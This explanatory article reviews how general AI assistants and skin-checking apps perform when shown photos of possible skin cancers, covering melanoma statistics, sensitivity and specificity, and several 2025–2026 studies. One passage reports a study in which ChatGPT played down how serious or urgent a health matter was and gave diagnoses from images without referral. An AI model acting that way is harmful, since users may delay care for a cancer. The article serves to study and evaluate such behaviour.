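# How a general AI assistant should respond to photos of possible skin cancers

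## Skin cancer, photographs and the decision a user faces

General assistants (chatbots built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) accept photographs as well as text, and people can use them to ask about their skin. In a typical case, someone notices that a mole on their calf has grown over the summer and is now darker on one side. They photograph it with a phone and ask the assistant whether it is cancer. They have to decide whether to show the mole to a doctor, and how soon. The assistant has to answer from one picture and a sentence or two of text.

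Doctors call any distinct spot, mole, growth or sore on the skin a lesion. The great majority of lesions are harmless, but a few are cancers, and an early cancer can look very much like a harmless one.

### The cancers and what they resemble

Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. It is less common than the other main skin cancers but much more likely to spread and kill. It often appears as a new dark spot or a change in an old mole, though some melanomas are pink and have little pigment.

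Basal cell carcinoma is the most common skin cancer. It tends to look like a pearly bump, or a sore that heals and breaks open again, usually on the face or neck. It grows slowly and very rarely spreads to other organs, but over the years it destroys the tissue around it, which is especially serious beside an eye or nostril. Squamous cell carcinoma usually forms a scaly or crusted lump that is sometimes tender. Surgeons cure most of these by cutting them out, but a small share spread and can be fatal.

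Actinic keratosis is a rough, scaly patch on the scalp, face or hands caused by long exposure to the sun. It is not a cancer, but a small proportion of these patches turn into squamous cell carcinoma, so doctors often treat them. Anyone who scores an assistant's answers as "cancer" or "harmless" therefore has to decide which category to put it in.

Two harmless lesions, the ordinary mole and the seborrhoeic keratosis, cause most of the confusion with melanoma. A mole is a cluster of melanocytes. A seborrhoeic keratosis is a waxy brown growth that looks stuck on to the skin and becomes very common with age. Early melanomas often resemble both, as Frederickson, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT Fusion*, a study of AI systems for melanoma diagnosis. A seborrhoeic keratosis can also look like a melanoma, nearly black with a ragged edge, and frighten its owner more than a small early melanoma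 would. Checklists of warning signs only partly help people tell these lesions apart.

### What a delay can cost

About 112,000 people in the United States will be diagnosed with melanoma in 2026, and 8,510 will die of it, according to *Statistics at a Glance*, a summary from SEER, the National Cancer Institute's registry programme. The first figure excludes melanomas in situ, which have not yet grown below the top layer of the skin. The American Cancer Society (2026) expects 122,680 of those.

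Figures for the other skin cancers are much rougher because cancer registries do not track them, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that nearly 5 million skin cancer cases are treated in the country each year. Melanoma makes up only about 1% of skin cancers but causes a large majority of the deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*. These figures do not quite agree, since 112,000 out of 5 million is over 2%, but that is unsurprising without registry data on the common cancers.

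Survival after melanoma depends heavily on how far it has spread by the time a doctor finds it. SEER reports a five-year relative survival of 100% for melanomas that have not spread, 76% for those that have reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% for those that have reached distant parts of the body. Doctors find 77% of cases at the first stage and 5% at the last. Relative survival leaves out deaths from other causes by comparing patients with similar people who do not have the cancer. A figure of 100% means that the patients did as well as those people over five years, though some may still have died of melanoma during that time or later.

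The gap between 100% and 34% survival doesn't measure the effect of waiting a few weeks. Some melanomas that doctors find late grew fast and would have been hard to catch at any point. Some that they find early were growing slowly, and a few would never have done harm (overdiagnosis). Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a delay. Finding melanoma earlier almost certainly improves survival, though, because a melanoma that stays in the skin is curable with a fairly minor operation and one that has spread often can't be cured. The survival figures are therefore a good reason to tell someone not to leave a suspicious mole until next year, but a much weaker reason to choose two weeks over four. With a basal cell carcinoma, a few months' delay will more often mean a larger wound and scar.

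### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

A doctor first asks when the lesion appeared, whether it has changed or bled, whether the patient or a close relative has had skin cancer, how much sun the patient has had, and whether they take drugs that suppress the immune system. The doctor then looks at the lesion in good light and touches it, since an actinic keratosis is often easier to feel than to see. Ideally the doctor also checks the rest of the skin, because the lesion that worries the patient may not be the dangerous one, and patients can easily miss a melanoma on their back. One person's moles tend to resemble each other, so a mole that looks different from the rest deserves attention.

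The next step is dermoscopy, in which the doctor examines the lesion through an illuminated magnifying lens that cuts out surface glare and shows patterns of pigment and blood vessels the naked eye misses. Frederickson and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted and best validated imaging method for detecting melanoma. If the doctor is still suspicious, the last step is a biopsy, in which the doctor removes some or all of the lesion under local anaesthetic and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Researchers call the resulting diagnosis biopsy-confirmed, and they prefer to judge all other assessments against it. Even dermatologists remove many harmless lesions for each melanoma they find.

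A phone photo can replace part of one of these steps, the visual examination of the lesion. It doesn't convey texture and often gives no scale, its colours depend on the lighting and the camera, and it leaves out the rest of the skin. Phone users normally lack a dermoscope, and no photo can replace a biopsy. The assistant can recover only one missing piece, the history, by asking the user for it.

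The assistant's task is also smaller than the doctor's, because it does not have to get the diagnosis right. If it mistakes a melanoma for a squamous cell carcinoma, the person still goes to a doctor, who can correct the diagnosis. Mistaking a melanoma for a benign seborrhoeic keratosis is more dangerous, because the person may then not see a doctor at all.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant a photo of a lesion, and 20 of the lesions are cancers. All the numbers here are invented.

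| | Cancer | Harmless lesion | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant advises an examination | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Assistant does not | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the assistant flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it does not flag, here 784 out of 980, or 80%. The two people in the second row with cancer receive false reassurance if the assistant tells them that the lesion is harmless, or lets them conclude it. The 196 people with a harmless lesion and advice to see a doctor have had a false alarm. (An assistant can also raise a false alarm without advising anything, simply by worrying someone.)

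Although both percentages seem high, only about one in twelve of the people this assistant sends to a doctor has cancer. This is because cancer is rare in the group. An assistant can also easily improve either number by letting the other get worse. For example, one that sent all 1,000 people to a doctor would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A claim that an assistant "catches 95% of skin cancers" therefore means little without the number of harmless lesions the assistant also flags.

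The two errors do different kinds of harm. A false alarm causes worry, takes up an appointment that someone else could have used, and sometimes leaves a biopsy scar. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes a dentist whose patients arrive worried that they need a lot of work because of a chatbot's reading of a photo of their teeth. That is one clinician's impression, and it concerns teeth, but a photo of a mole could plausibly have the same effect. False reassurance delays diagnosis, and the person may stop watching the lesion because the question seems settled. Sensitivity counts a missed slow-growing basal cell carcinoma the same as a missed melanoma.

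### How many people ask

Many adults now ask chatbots about health. A February and March poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research group, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year. In KFF's May poll (2026), 29% said they did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Using a June survey by the Pew Research Center, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use chatbots for health, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF put that last use, the most important one here, at 16%.

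OpenAI's own figures are larger. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million do so each day. Seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours.

None of these organisations has published a count of skin photos, and no such count appears to exist. KFF found that 13% of adults had uploaded personal medical information, but its examples were test results and doctors' notes. The closest available figure comes from Microsoft, where Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations by topic for *How people use Copilot for Health*. Practical advice on skin and hair made up 7.3% of the questions about conditions and their care. Those questions made up 8% of Copilot's health conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered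 Copilot Health for patient data and insights*, so advice on skin and hair accounted for about 0.6% of health conversations. This is a poor proxy for skin photos. It could be too high because it includes questions about hair, or too low because it excludes questions about new spots that were categorised as symptoms.

Younger adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for health, but less likely to get melanoma. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. In SEER's data, about 57% of new melanoma cases are in people aged 65 or older, and about 4% are in people under 35. If skin photos follow the general trend, many will come from people at low risk. Some will be of a parent or grandparent, though. In the Microsoft data, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of someone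 else.

Among adults who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Around four in ten may have relied on the chatbot's answer alone, though many of them presumably had nothing that needed a doctor.

### What an assistant can reply

An assistant that receives the photo of the mole has roughly six replies open to it.

- It can refuse to comment on the picture, usually while suggesting a doctor. This avoids false reassurance, but the person with a melanoma gets no more reason to hurry than the person with a freckle.
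- It can describe only, for instance as a brown spot with two shades and an uneven border, and leave the person to work out what that means. Some will take a calm description for good news.
- It can name a diagnosis, such as seborrhoeic keratosis. Even when the name is right, the person may not know what to do about it.
- It can reassure, and tell the person that the lesion is harmless. This will be correct for most people who ask, and it does the most damage when it is wrong.
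- It can advise watching: take another photo in a few weeks, and see a doctor if the lesion has changed. Telling the person which changes should bring them back, and by when, is what doctors call safety-netting. Without those details the advice is close to plain reassurance.
- It can advise an appointment with a time limit, for example within two weeks.

Real replies often mix these types of response, which makes them harder to score than the table suggests. An assistant that refuses to assess every photo but adds "see a dermatologist" has flagged every lesion, so its sensitivity is perfect even though it assessed none of them. A reply that only describes the lesion fits neither row. Researchers need a rule for scoring such replies, and the sensitivity they report depends partly on that rule.

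There is some evidence on what assistants do in practice, though it is not specific to skin. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another AI model rate the safety of the replies. It rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. One of the researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, ChatGPT had gone beyond its scope without referring the person to a professional, or had played down how serious or urgent the matter was. In a quarter, it had offered or encouraged a diagnosis from symptoms, images or lab reports without adequate safeguards. The one-in-five figure is a loose estimate because the ratings came from a model and the users were paid volunteers, but the same failures could occur with a photo of a mole. In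 a British survey from March 2026, reported by Pharmacy Business, 15% of people had consulted a chatbot instead of arranging to see a GP. A fifth of those said it had not prompted them to seek professional help, though some of them will not have needed any.

Even a correct referral can be too vague to be much use. Frederickson and colleagues cite a mean wait of 50 days for a new patient's dermatology appointment in the United States. Someone told only to "see a dermatologist" may book the first appointment offered, but if the advice includes "within two weeks", they will know that a 50-day wait is too long and can ask for an earlier appointment or see a family doctor first.

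## How accurately general assistants read photographs of skin lesions

Some researchers test how accurately an assistant reads photos of skin lesions by asking it to name the lesion and comparing its answer with the biopsy result. Others count only whether it raised the possibility of cancer, which is closer to what the user needs. An assistant that often names lesions incorrectly can still be passable at spotting cancers.

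### Naming the lesion

The most recent test appears to be *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (October 2026), in which the dermatologist Magnus Lynch showed images of 200 biopsy-confirmed lesions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For each lesion, the assistants got a clinical close-up and a dermoscopic image from the public dataset MILK10k, and no other information. Lynch asked them, as a clinician might, for the most likely of six diagnoses (or "unsure"), a second choice, a confidence rating, and whether the patient could safely go without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. Neither assistant refused a case.

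Lynch also tested Inception v3, a general-purpose image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. He first retrained it on 68,011 skin images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, leaving out the test lesions and every other photo of the same lesions or patients. The retraining took about twenty minutes and produced a specialist classifier, though deliberately not one of the best. The table shows how often each system's first choice was correct.

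| Biopsy result | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Retrained 2015 network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The network was right 62% of the time and each assistant 42%. Random guessing among the six diagnoses would give about 33 correct answers, so the assistants do get some useful information from the images. The gap of 40 lesions between them and the network is much too large to be due to chance. The gaps within single rows are less reliable. In particular, the three systems recognised 8, 11 and 13 of the 30 melanomas, which is close enough that they may be equally good at recognising melanoma. When Lynch also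 counted a correct second choice, the network got 173 lesions right and the assistants 134 and 138.

Each assistant overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra answered basal cell carcinoma for 75 lesions, though only 25 lesions had it, which makes its perfect score on that diagnosis less impressive. Claude Fable 5.1 answered actinic keratosis for 53 lesions, though only 20 lesions had it.

These habits affect safety less than accuracy. GPT-6 Astra called 8 of the 30 melanomas melanoma and 14 basal cell carcinoma, so it named a cancer for at least 22. The network recognised more melanomas, but it called 8 others moles and 6 seborrhoeic keratoses. Going by first choices alone, the network gave 14 melanomas a harmless name, and GPT-6 Astra gave one to at most 8. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because Lynch set a separate threshold for it, and a cautious threshold can flag a lesion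 even when its most likely diagnosis is harmless. Even so, although the network made far more correct diagnoses, it would not obviously send more people with melanoma to a doctor.

GPT-6 Astra's tendency to answer "basal cell carcinoma" can also delay treatment, because a person given that answer may reasonably think it is safe to wait a few months, which is unwise if the lesion is a melanoma. The tendency also causes false alarms. GPT-6 Astra gave this answer for 36 lesions besides the true basal cell carcinomas and the 14 melanomas. It misidentified only 23 squamous cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses in total, so at least 13 of the 36 were moles or seborrhoeic keratoses.

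Individual cases show errors in both directions. Lynch's article opens with a melanoma on an ear, less than 0.8 mm thick. Both assistants called it a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised discharge, while the network classified it correctly. Another thin melanoma had very little pigment, and GPT-6 Astra called it a basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence. Stated confidence is generally a weak guide, as a later section explains. Both assistants also mistook a seborrhoeic keratosis on a leg for an actinic keratosis and advised against discharge, a false alarm that would have done little harm.

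The network's lead might be smaller on a blurry phone photo. It relied mostly on the dermoscopic image, which a phone user can't supply. It was also trained on the archive run by the same collaboration that released the test images, so its training data probably included many lesions photographed in a similar way.

### How doctors and specialist classifiers do

Expert dermatologists fall far short of a perfect score on hard cases, so 42% shouldn't be judged against one. In a study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues compared 652 physicians with three specialist AI models. The physicians completed 1,092 test rounds on a pool of 1,117 cases, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that each case combined clinical and dermoscopic images with the patient's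 history, and that the researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours.

The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories. Expert dermatologists were 74.2% accurate, according to Dermatology Times. Physicians of all levels, some with less than a year of experience, averaged 65.9%, according to ConsultantLive, and an older network of the same broad kind as Lynch's scored 56.7%. PanDerm, a newer model trained on large collections of skin images, scored 72.2%, better than the less experienced doctors and slightly worse than the experts.

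None of the three models was a general assistant, and the percentages are not directly comparable with Lynch's because the lesions, categories and information supplied all differed. Still, the percentages suggest that an expert with a dermoscopic image and a history correctly identifies roughly three in four difficult lesions. An assistant that correctly identifies 42% of lesions when given six options is probably well below that standard, even allowing for the missing history.

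According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the AI systems had higher specificity, while the physicians favoured sensitivity. Favouring sensitivity is usually better, within limits, for someone deciding whether to get a mole examined.

### When the right cancer is missing from the list

Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical photographs rather than dermoscopic images. The 656 photographs showed biopsied lesions from Stanford clinics, 171 of them cancers. In February and March 2026, they uploaded every photo to the assistants' ordinary browser versions and asked for the three most likely diagnoses in order, without explanations.

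ChatGPT put the confirmed diagnosis first on its list of possible diagnoses for 23.0% of the lesions and somewhere on the list for 45.4%. The figures for Gemini were 31.6% and 53.5%. Of the 171 cancer cases, ChatGPT left the confirmed diagnosis off the list in 86 (50.3%) and Gemini in 55 (32.2%).

Bhagwat and colleagues call such an omission a "lethal miss", but they warn readers not to treat it as a missed cancer, because the list may contain a different cancer, which could still send the person to a doctor. The researchers therefore also counted how often the list contained any cancer at all. By that measure sensitivity was 67.3% for ChatGPT and 81.3% for Gemini. Their percentages allow a fuller breakdown of the 171 cancers:

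| What the list contained | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The confirmed cancer | 85 | 116 |
| Only a different cancer | 30 | 23 |
| No cancer | 56 | 32 |

In about a third of ChatGPT's omissions, and two fifths of Gemini's, the model therefore mistook one cancer for another. The omissions in the bottom row are more worrying, because ChatGPT's lists contained no hint of cancer for one cancer in three, and Gemini's for nearly one in five.

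This came with a very large number of false alarms. Specificity was 42.5% for ChatGPT and 22.9% for Gemini, which listed at least one cancer for 374 of the 485 harmless lesions. Cancers made up 26% of the whole set, 27% of the lesions that Gemini flagged, and 29% of those that ChatGPT flagged. A lesion that Gemini flagged was therefore almost no more likely to be cancerous than one picked at random, and a lesion that ChatGPT flagged was only slightly more likely to be.

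The scoring rule explains some of this. A careful doctor who has to give three possible diagnoses for a dark mole will often list melanoma third, and under this rule that counts as flagging a cancer. In a normal conversation, the same doctor might tell the patient that the mole is probably fine. But the assistants also ranked cancer first for benign lesions, often mistaking moles and seborrhoeic keratoses for melanoma, and warts for squamous cell carcinoma.

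### Missing cancers or flagging nearly everything

Assistants from different years and companies have made opposite errors, some flagging too many harmless lesions and others missing too many melanomas. Wang, Amugo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images*, cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 96.8% of melanomas but cleared only 18.4% of harmless lesions. In their own test on a similar sample of 500 images, GPT-5 flagged 65.1% of melanomas and cleared 76.8% of harmless lesions. Overall accuracy rose from 58% to 71%, so some of the change is progress, but GPT-5 missed about a third of the melanomas, while GPT-4o had missed very few.

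The same study shows how much a scoring rule can inflate an assistant's measured accuracy. On another set of 100 images, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 72% when it had to choose between melanoma and benign. When the researchers instead accepted the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of three, the figures rose to 100% and 86%. Under that rule, a list that contains both "melanoma" and "mole" is correct if the lesion is either one. Bhagwat and colleagues would have scored the same list as a false alarm if the lesion was a mole.

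Boostani, Lallas and colleagues found much better results on clinical photos from a Budapest hospital (*Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi*, 2025). GPT-4o had 90.6% sensitivity and 79.4% specificity for melanoma, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 79.6% sensitivity and 90.6% specificity. Newer assistants have done worse in other studies, so these photos were probably easier. The patients with moles were on average 25 years younger than those with melanoma, so the assistants may have got some answers right from how old the skin looked.

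In the Budapest test, dermoscopic images, which help trained doctors, strengthened each assistant's existing bias. GPT-4o called many more moles melanoma, and its specificity fell to 53.7%. Gemini missed more melanomas, and its sensitivity fell to 56.4%, while its specificity rose to 98.8%.

Two studies from spring 2026 required the assistants to give a single verdict, benign or malignant. *From ABCD to AI*, by Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, used 100 clinical close-ups, half of them of cancers, chosen to resemble a good smartphone photo. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, by a team from Germany and Switzerland, used 52 dermoscopic images, half of moles and half of invasive melanomas, and took the majority verdict of three attempts. The table shows their results alongside those from the lists of three diagnoses.

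| Test | What the assistant had to give | Assistant | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhagwat and colleagues, clinical photos | Three diagnoses | ChatGPT 5.2 | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 22.9% |
| Andrei and colleagues, clinical photos | Benign or malignant | GPT-5 | 48% | 82% |
| | | Gemini 3 | 48% | 94% |
| | | Grok 4 | 52% | 82% |
| *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, dermoscopic images | Benign or malignant | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 65.4% |
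| | | GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 76.9% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made opposite errors in two studies. In one, it raised the possibility of cancer for more than three quarters of the harmless lesions, and in the other, it missed 22 of 26 melanomas and raised no false alarms. The second sample is small, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%, but even 34% is far below 81%.

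The two studies used different images, which may account for part of the gap. The question also differed, and that alone could change the results a lot. For example, an assistant might consider a lesion 60% likely to be a mole and 30% likely to be a melanoma. If it has to answer in one word, it says "benign", and the researchers record a missed melanoma. The same reading of the picture would count as a success if the assistant had to list three diagnoses, because melanoma would be second on the list.

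These figures depend heavily on where the researcher, or the assistant's developer, sets the threshold for flagging a lesion, so they are not fixed properties of Gemini or ChatGPT. None of the studies scored the ordinary prose an assistant writes when a worried person asks about a mole, and nobody can safely infer from the table whether that prose would tend to flag lesions or let them pass.

Drawing the line between benign and malignant in a better place would still leave many errors. Andrei and colleagues found that all three assistants called the same 20 of the 50 cancers benign. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect six or seven such cases. The assistants seem to misjudge the same cancers, so checking one chatbot's reassuring answer with another gives a user much less protection than two independent opinions normally would.

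The same assistant can also give different verdicts on the same image. The German and Swiss team asked each question three times in separate rounds, and the verdict changed at least once for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the assistant.

### Cancers on dark skin

Bhagwat and colleagues divided their photos into three groups by Fitzpatrick skin type. This six-point scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and doctors often use it as a rough stand-in for skin colour. Types I and II are the lightest, and V and VI the darkest. Each answer scored three points if it listed the confirmed diagnosis first, two if second, one if third and none if the diagnosis was missing.

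For cancers, Gemini averaged about 2.1 points on the light and intermediate skin types, compared with about 1.4 for ChatGPT. Both scored lower on the darkest group, where Gemini lost its advantage, averaging 0.65 to ChatGPT's 0.69.

The assistants did worse on dark skin only when the lesion was a cancer. For harmless lesions, Gemini scored almost the same on the darkest skin as on the lightest (0.96 and 0.99), and ChatGPT scored slightly higher on the darkest (1.02 against 0.78). These scores don't support the explanation that dark skin makes any lesion harder to read in a photo. The assistants may have learned from too few pictures of cancer on dark skin, a shortage that earlier research has linked to similar gaps. The mix of cancers may also have differed between the groups, with more unusual kinds among the 48 cancers on the darkest skin. The researchers left the question of which diagnoses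 account for the gap to later studies.

A low score for naming also doesn't show how many of these cancers the assistants failed to flag at all, because some of the lists may have included a different cancer. Until someone counts misnamed and missed cancers separately, it seems prudent to give a reassuring answer less weight when the lesion is on dark skin than when it is on light skin.

The researchers mainly wanted to see whether telling the assistant the person's skin type would help. Scores were slightly higher with the correct label than with no label, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then tried wrong labels, such as describing someone with very light skin as type V–VI. With the most extreme mislabelling, ChatGPT omitted the confirmed cancer from 63 of 97 lists, up from 55 with no label. It dropped the cancer from ten lists that had included it and added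 it to two that had not. Gemini's omissions rose only from 42 to 43.

The ChatGPT result is suggestive but weak, because each photo was submitted only once with each label and an assistant can give different answers to the same question. A ten-to-two split is unlikely to arise by chance alone, but it could. Few users will mention a Fitzpatrick type, so the result matters more for developers, who might add a guessed skin type to the prompt without the user seeing it. There is some sign that a bad guess does harm, and none that adding a guess helps.

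### Test images and the photos people send

Models can do much worse on real patients than on well-known collections of images. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four smaller models on three public datasets and on 5,811 cases from hospitals. In the hospital cases, doctors from other departments had photographed a patient's skin and asked a dermatologist for advice. The researchers checked whether the dermatologist's diagnosis was among a model's top three.

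GPT-4.1 succeeded in 32% to 49% of cases on the public datasets, but in only 25% of the hospital cases. MedGemma, the best of the smaller models, succeeded in 20% to 40% of the public cases and 13% of the hospital ones. One reason for the drop is that about 44% of the hospital patients' conditions were severe, against about 19% in the public data. These results are weak evidence of how a current assistant would do with a single mole, because GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the cases covered all kinds of skin problems, not mainly cancers. But the drop is a good reason to distrust any score from a public dataset alone.

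Adding the referring doctor's note raised GPT-4.1's score to 39%. Most of the models improved considerably with the notes, but the notes also made some correct answers wrong. When the note did not suggest a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 corrected about a fifth of the cases it had got wrong from the photo alone, but went wrong on about a third of those it had got right. Its score rose in these cases only because it had so many wrong answers to correct. When the note did suggest a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 scored 47%, presumably in part by repeating the doctor's suggestion.

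Jiang and colleagues also asked dermatologists to read the explanations from some of the smaller models. Those from the better models were mostly factually sound whether or not the diagnosis was right, so a user can't count on catching a mistake by looking for false statements. The wrong answers stood out for their vague descriptions of the skin.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested models on the images most like those users send. They gave three cheaper models 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of photos that members of the public took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had already judged each case. Dolphin and Knowles left out one dermatologist at a time, then compared that dermatologist's answers and the models' answers with those of the other two.

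In 68% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models, named at least one condition that either of two dermatologists had named. A third dermatologist did so in 74% of cases. On the strictest measure, whether the first choice matched the two dermatologists' joint first choice, the model scored 29.1% and the third dermatologist 28.6%.

This result mostly shows how often dermatologists disagree when they have only a patient's photo, so it is weak evidence that the model is as accurate as they are. The 78 cases were harder than average, included rashes and infections as well as growths, and had no biopsies to confirm the diagnoses. A model that agrees with dermatologists as often as they agree with each other could still miss the same cancers that they miss. The finding also makes GPT-4.1's 49% in the SCIN result from Jiang and colleagues look less poor, because the dermatologists who supplied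 the answers would not have scored anywhere near 100% against each other.

Researchers must therefore choose between photos from the public, which rarely come with a biopsy, and photos of biopsied lesions, which are an unusual selection. Lynch points out that a mole that was removed is one that worried a clinician. The plain brown moles and freckles that make up much of what people notice on their skin hardly appear in biopsy test sets, because no doctor would remove them. An assistant that struggles with the strange moles in these sets may do well with ordinary ones, so its specificity among real users is probably higher than in the studies.

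If Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged lesions at the same rates as in the Stanford photos, then among 1,000 users, 20 of whom had cancer, it would flag about 16 of the cancers and 756 harmless lesions. Most of those false alarms might disappear if the harmless lesions were typical of those people have. No study here measured how many would disappear, and an assistant that flags most biopsied moles could still flag a large share of ordinary ones.

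The bias in sensitivity is harder to work out, because there are two opposing effects and it isn't clear which is bigger. A biopsy collection contains only cancers that a doctor found suspicious enough to remove, so a melanoma that looks harmless is left out, or enters later, when it has grown and become easier to recognise. This raises the published sensitivities. But some people wait a long time before asking about a sore, and their cancers may be larger and more obvious than the thin melanomas in Lynch's examples, which would make the published sensitivities too low for them.

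Another problem is that public test images may have been in the internet material that assistants learn from, perhaps with the diagnosis attached, which would make the scores too high. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about their own study. It could also apply to Lynch's test, because MILK10k has been public since 2025, though the assistants would probably have scored higher than 42% if they had memorised the answers.

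Many of these tests use dermoscopic images, but older assistants, at least, may not do worse without them. In the Budapest results, GPT-4o had a better balance of errors on plain photos than on dermoscopic images. Specialist classifiers probably lose more accuracy on plain photos, because so many of their training images are dermoscopic, but they may still keep an advantage. Bhagwat and colleagues cite a 1,000-case comparison based on smartphone images and clinical details, in which specialised networks beat GPT-4o on most measures. Lynch's result comes from paired images that almost no phone user could send, and repeating the test with the close-ups alone would be easy and useful.

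## How skin-checking apps and symptom checkers have performed

Phone apps for checking moles existed long before chatbots accepted photos. The user photographs a lesion, and the app returns a risk rating using a specialist classifier or, in early apps, a simpler method. With symptom checkers, the user describes symptoms in words, and the tool suggests a cause, how urgent the problem is, or both. Researchers have tested both kinds of tool for years, and one Dutch study also showed what users' doctors later found, which no test of a general assistant has shown.

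### Ten apps on the same lesions

On 1 December 2026, Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues published a test of ten AI apps in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used photos of 193 lesions, of which 83 were cancers or precancers (including 20 melanomas) and 110 were harmless. They set targets of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Two apps met the sensitivity target, one met the specificity target, and none met both.

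According to the Russian news article *Apps with Artificial Intelligence Recognised Skin Cancer Poorly* (Gomenyuk, 2026), the apps' sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%. The least sensitive app missed 48 of the 83 cancers and precancers, and the most sensitive missed 3. Specificity ranged from 0% to 80%. The app with 0% specificity flagged every harmless lesion, so its warnings gave users no useful information.

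For melanoma alone, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. ABC News reports that one app missed all 20 melanomas. Two others caught all 20, but Gomenyuk puts their specificity at no more than 15%, which is only slightly better than flagging everything. Chance can't explain a gap this wide, even in a sample of only 20 melanomas. An app that misses all 20 almost certainly catches fewer than 17% of similar melanomas in the long run, and one that catches all 20 very probably catches more than 83%.

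Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity also varied widely between studies, but those studies used different images and questions. The ten apps were all tested on the same lesions, so the differences in their results come mainly from the apps themselves. Someone browsing an app store has little chance of telling good apps from bad ones. A 2024 analysis in *JAMA Dermatology* found that apps claiming to diagnose skin conditions lacked supporting evidence, according to ReachMD's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024).

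The main sensitivity figures count a missed actinic keratosis the same as a missed melanoma. An app could therefore fall short of the 90% target mostly by failing to flag actinic keratoses, which are rough patches that can wait. The melanoma results don't have this problem, but they are no more encouraging.

### Older app studies

The results from 2026 are similar to those from six years earlier. In *Algorithm based smartphone apps for assessment of the risk of skin cancer*, a 2020 review in the *BMJ*, Freeman and colleagues found only nine studies that had tested such apps. They judged the apps' accuracy variable and unreliable. In one study, an app called SkinScan classified all 15 lesions as harmless, though five were melanomas, according to DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*.

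SkinVision, a Dutch app that is still the best studied, did better. In two studies covering 252 lesions, 61 of them cancers or precancers, it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 users had cancer, it would flag 16 of the cancers and about 216 harmless lesions. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 92%. Freeman and colleagues expected worse results in ordinary use, because clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the photos in these studies. Phone users may photograph the wrong spot or take a blurry picture.

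Most specialist classifiers can only choose from the diagnoses in their training data. In a 2022 study led by Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, the algorithms were 59% accurate on average but only 6% accurate on a diagnosis that they had not seen in training, according to Practical Dermatology's *Apps to detect skin cancer not ready for prime time*. A general assistant may partly avoid this problem because its training text covers most skin diseases, so it can name a rare one, but it may not recognise one in a photo.

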